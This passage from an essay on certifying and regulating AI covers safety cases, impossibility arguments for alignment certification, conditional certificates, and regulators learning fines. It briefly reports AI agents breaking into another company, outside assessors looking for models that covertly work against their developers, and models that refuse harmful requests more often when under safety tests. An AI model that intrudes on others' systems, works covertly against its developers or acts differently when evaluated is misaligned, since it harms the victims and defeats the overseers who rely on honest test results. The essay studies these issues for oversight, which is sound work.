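Some safety engineers have extended these cases to ethical claims. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues, covers the whole system and considers safety alongside matters such as privacy and equity. It draws on an earlier pattern by Porter and colleagues, in which whoever makes the case must show that the system's benefits, its remaining risks and its limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone it affects.

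This would improve the hotline's case, because whoever writes it would have to list parents among the people affected and state what they gain and lose. The county would still have to choose and defend a fair distribution, since the pattern does not define one. The work consists of argument patterns and illustrations, which help find gaps but do not show that agencies with such a case treat people better than agencies without one.

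In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published its own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" because it thinks the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult to match.

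The best feature of the proposal is the way it looks for defeaters. As Bu Shuqing reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another team member has to write a dissent report that looks for holes in the case. The Nimrod's safety case had no opponent of this kind. The training team must respond to the report, and then senior leaders review the case. Any of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause the affected runs.

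But the guidelines are narrow in scope. They cover reinforcement learning and not the deployment of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. These measures are broader but still concern OpenAI's models and safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also assigns the safety case to the model's developer and leaves out businesses that build products on the model. A county that used such a product would have to write its own safety case, with the developer's as one piece of evidence.

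The reviewers with a veto also work for OpenAI. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but readers will still have to take some conclusions on trust.

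Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the proposal for safety cases might not be enough, but would be far ahead of present practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. That seems reasonable. A safety case for the hotline would be harder to make in one respect, because people disagree much more about fairness than about whether AI agents should break into other companies.

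### The case against certification

Some researchers think that nobody could certify an advanced AI system, even with unlimited access to it. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) lists three properties people might want in a certification method. A sound method never certifies a misaligned system, a complete method never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable method's running time stays manageable as models grow. Agarwal argues that a method can have any two of these properties but not all three. For example, certifying every system would be quick and would never reject an aligned one, but it would also certify misaligned ones.

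One obstacle to certification is the computation it requires. Checking even simple properties of an ordinary neural network is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no method can solve all such problems quickly. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour in every case. Agarwal notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which have a fixed context window and finite precision, so for them the difficulty is running time.

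The other obstacle is that an assessor may not observe the behaviour that distinguishes an aligned system from a misaligned one. For example, a program might receive a number between 0 and 1 and approve it if it is above a threshold. The program counts as aligned if it approves at least 95 per cent of the range, so its threshold must be no higher than 0.05. A program with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. An assessor who tests no numbers in that band cannot tell the programs apart, and must reject both to avoid certifying the misaligned one.

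More tests shrink the problem without removing it. With n tests, at least one gap between them is 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. If the boundary between good and bad programs falls in the middle of that gap, a cautious assessor wrongly rejects good programs across a range of at least

1/(2(n + 1))

which is 5 per cent of the whole range for nine tests.

Agarwal's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that models are complex enough to compute almost anything. The second is that alignment must cover an open-ended range of inputs, so that for any finite set of tests, some aligned and misaligned systems behave identically. The second assumption matters more, because the result about observation follows almost directly from it.

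An assessor who knows how the program in this example works can avoid the problem by testing 0.05. If the program approves that number, its threshold must be lower and it is aligned. This one test gives the right verdict on every program except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. An assessor who could look inside the program could read the threshold without running a test. Large neural networks are much harder to read, so the computational obstacle returns. However, that obstacle is a worst-case result and does not show that every network is hard to check.

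In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if an assessor has proved that today's version is safe, no general procedure can determine for every system whether its next version will be. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that, because real computers are finite, an assessor could in principle check every possibility for one fixed machine, although this could take impossibly long. He argues that an assessor could not do the same for all the machines it might turn into. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing in ways that affect its behaviour.

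### Certificates with conditions and expiry dates

These results rule out a general method for certifying every system in all circumstances for ever. Assessors can still certify restricted systems, give conditional guarantees, accept a known risk of error or renew certificates after changes.

Agarwal tried the first approach on a tiny neural network that was supposed to give an output of at least 0.5 for every point in a square. A method that analyses the network's internal calculations, instead of testing individual points, proved this for a smaller square with 49 per cent of the area. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, so evidence can come from more than finite testing. The method gave no verdict for squares with 64 per cent of the area or more. A proof may have been impossible for these, because the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points and may not have met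 the requirement everywhere.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) illustrates conditional guarantees. It combines certificates for separate steps of a system built on a language model into a limit on how much disturbance the whole system can tolerate. One certificate, for the system's sensitivity to small edits in a text, applies only if a certain inequality holds. In the paper's tests, the inequality held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries. The certificate was never wrong in these tests, but a company whose customers type short questions could seldom use it.

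*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* raises a similar objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove quantitative safety limits using a mathematical model of the world. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model, and for the hotline the model would have to include how supervisors read case files when they are tired.

Statistical assurance accepts some risk of error. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With nearly 12,000 discretionary reports a year at the hotline, that rate would still allow about 12 failures a year. At the same rate, a chatbot that answered ten million questions could fail 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the sample, which they may not after a change in policy.

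Agarwal wants anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three properties it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what falls outside it. A certificate for the hotline might cover one version of the tool for 12 months, used only for neglect reports and with a maximum caseload for each supervisor. It would lapse if the county changed the threshold for mandatory investigations. The EU's AI Act already has something similar. Certificates issued by independent bodies last at most four or five years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Limiting certificates in this way also answers much of Gumbau Mezquita's argument, provided somebody can keep a new version out of use until an assessor has checked it, which would be impossible if the system rewrote itself every hour.

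The theorems matter less for the hotline than they seem to, because its model produces one of 20 scores and assessors can study it thoroughly. Assessors would have more trouble finding out what happened to the families whose reports the county closed.

### Regulation as a learning problem

A regulator could also learn from results, as the RAND paper's fourth question proposes. A small example shows what it would have to learn.

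Suppose a regulator oversees 100 similar lenders. At each of them, equally creditworthy applicants from two groups have chances of getting a loan that differ by 10 percentage points. The state, in the language of reinforcement learning, is the average gap that the regulator observed last year. Its action is to set a fine of t thousand dollars for each point of the gap. Closing the gap to x points costs a lender (10 − x)² thousand dollars a year, so each further point costs more than the last. The lender chooses x to minimise

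(10 − x)² + tx

which gives x = 10 − t/2.

Suppose each point of the gap does $12,000 of harm to a lender's applicants each year. The regulator wants to minimize the sum of this harm and the lender's spending on improvements, so its reward should rise as that sum falls. The reward leaves out fines, because they only move money from lenders to the public.

| Fine per point | Gap the lender chooses | Harm to applicants | Lender's spending | Total |
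|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 points | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| $4,000 | 8 points | $96,000 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| $8,000 | 6 points | $72,000 | $16,000 | $88,000 |
| $12,000 | 4 points | $48,000 | $36,000 | $84,000 |
| $16,000 | 2 points | $24,000 | $64,000 | $88,000 |

The regulator does not need to know the lenders' costs in advance. When a fine of $8,000 leads them to stop at six points, the regulator can infer that going further would cost them more than $8,000 a point. After trying several fines, it could settle on $12,000.

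That fine equals the harm per point. Economists have long recommended charging people for the harm they do to others, so a regulator that knew the harm could have set the right fine immediately. Learning is more useful when the regulator has a target, such as a gap of four points, and doesn't know how firms will respond. But the regulator learns slowly, since it gets one observation a year, and applicants suffer while it tries fines that are too low.

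Researchers have therefore mostly let regulators learn in simulations. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues had one program learn to set taxes while simulated workers learned how to respond. The program's taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over standard tax policies. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), by Yaghini and colleagues, comes closer to the RAND question. In its simulation, a company builds a model, and two regulators, one for fairness and one for privacy, impose penalties. The regulators obtained stronger privacy when they announced their requirements first than when the company moved first.

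In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bornstein and colleagues have firms compete for an extra reward, which goes to those whose models comply better than their rivals'. In their experiments, this raised compliance by 20 per cent compared with simpler rules. All these results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how firms or workers behave, and none comes from a regulator using such a method on real companies.

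### When firms learn the measure

The workers in *The AI Economist* also learned, and some discovered that they could pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Lenders could similarly reduce the gap that the regulator observes without reducing the real one. For example, staff could discourage members of the disadvantaged group from applying if the model was likely to reject them, so that their rejections never appeared in the records.

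Suppose it costs a lender $6,000 to hide one point of the gap. If the fine is $4,000 a point, hiding isn't worthwhile. If the fine is $12,000 a point, the lender makes real improvements only while they cost less than $6,000 a point, which reduces the gap from ten points to seven, and hides the rest. The regulator then observes no gap, and a learning program would record a success, but the real gap is seven points, compared with four if lenders were honest. In this example the regulation does more harm than good, because the total cost is $135,000 ($84,000 in harm, $9,000 in improvements and $42,000 in hiding), compared with $120,000 with no fine.

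Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. AI models may produce misleading test results even if nobody intends it. Großmann cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety tests. A developer whose training data happened to include such texts could earn a better certificate for a model that was no safer in use.

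Game theorists call a rule incentive compatible if participants do best by pursuing their true interests openly, and its designer gets the desired result when they do. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) give the example of two greedy agents sharing a cake in their position paper, *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*. If the agent who cuts also chooses first, it takes everything. If it has to choose second, it will get the smaller piece, so it cuts the cake in half, although both agents are as greedy as before. The paper also suggests using automated methods to search for such rules in more complicated settings.

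The cake rule works because both agents can see the pieces. A lender that hides rejections is like a cutter who hides part of the cake, so the regulator needs a way to find what is hidden. It could send pairs of testers with matching finances to apply for loans. If it inspected one lender in ten each year and always detected hiding, a penalty of more than $60,000 for each hidden point would raise the expected cost of hiding that point above $12,000. Honest improvement would then be cheaper than hiding, and the lenders would go back to a real gap of four points. The regulator therefore still needs audits to check whether the outcomes it learns from are real.

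Fines would suit the Allegheny hotline less well, because the county would pay them with money it could have spent on families. A state regulator could instead make the county's permission to use the score depend on independently measured results. Serious injuries are rare, so the regulator would have to judge those results over several years. Reacting to each year's figure would often mean rewarding or punishing the county for luck.
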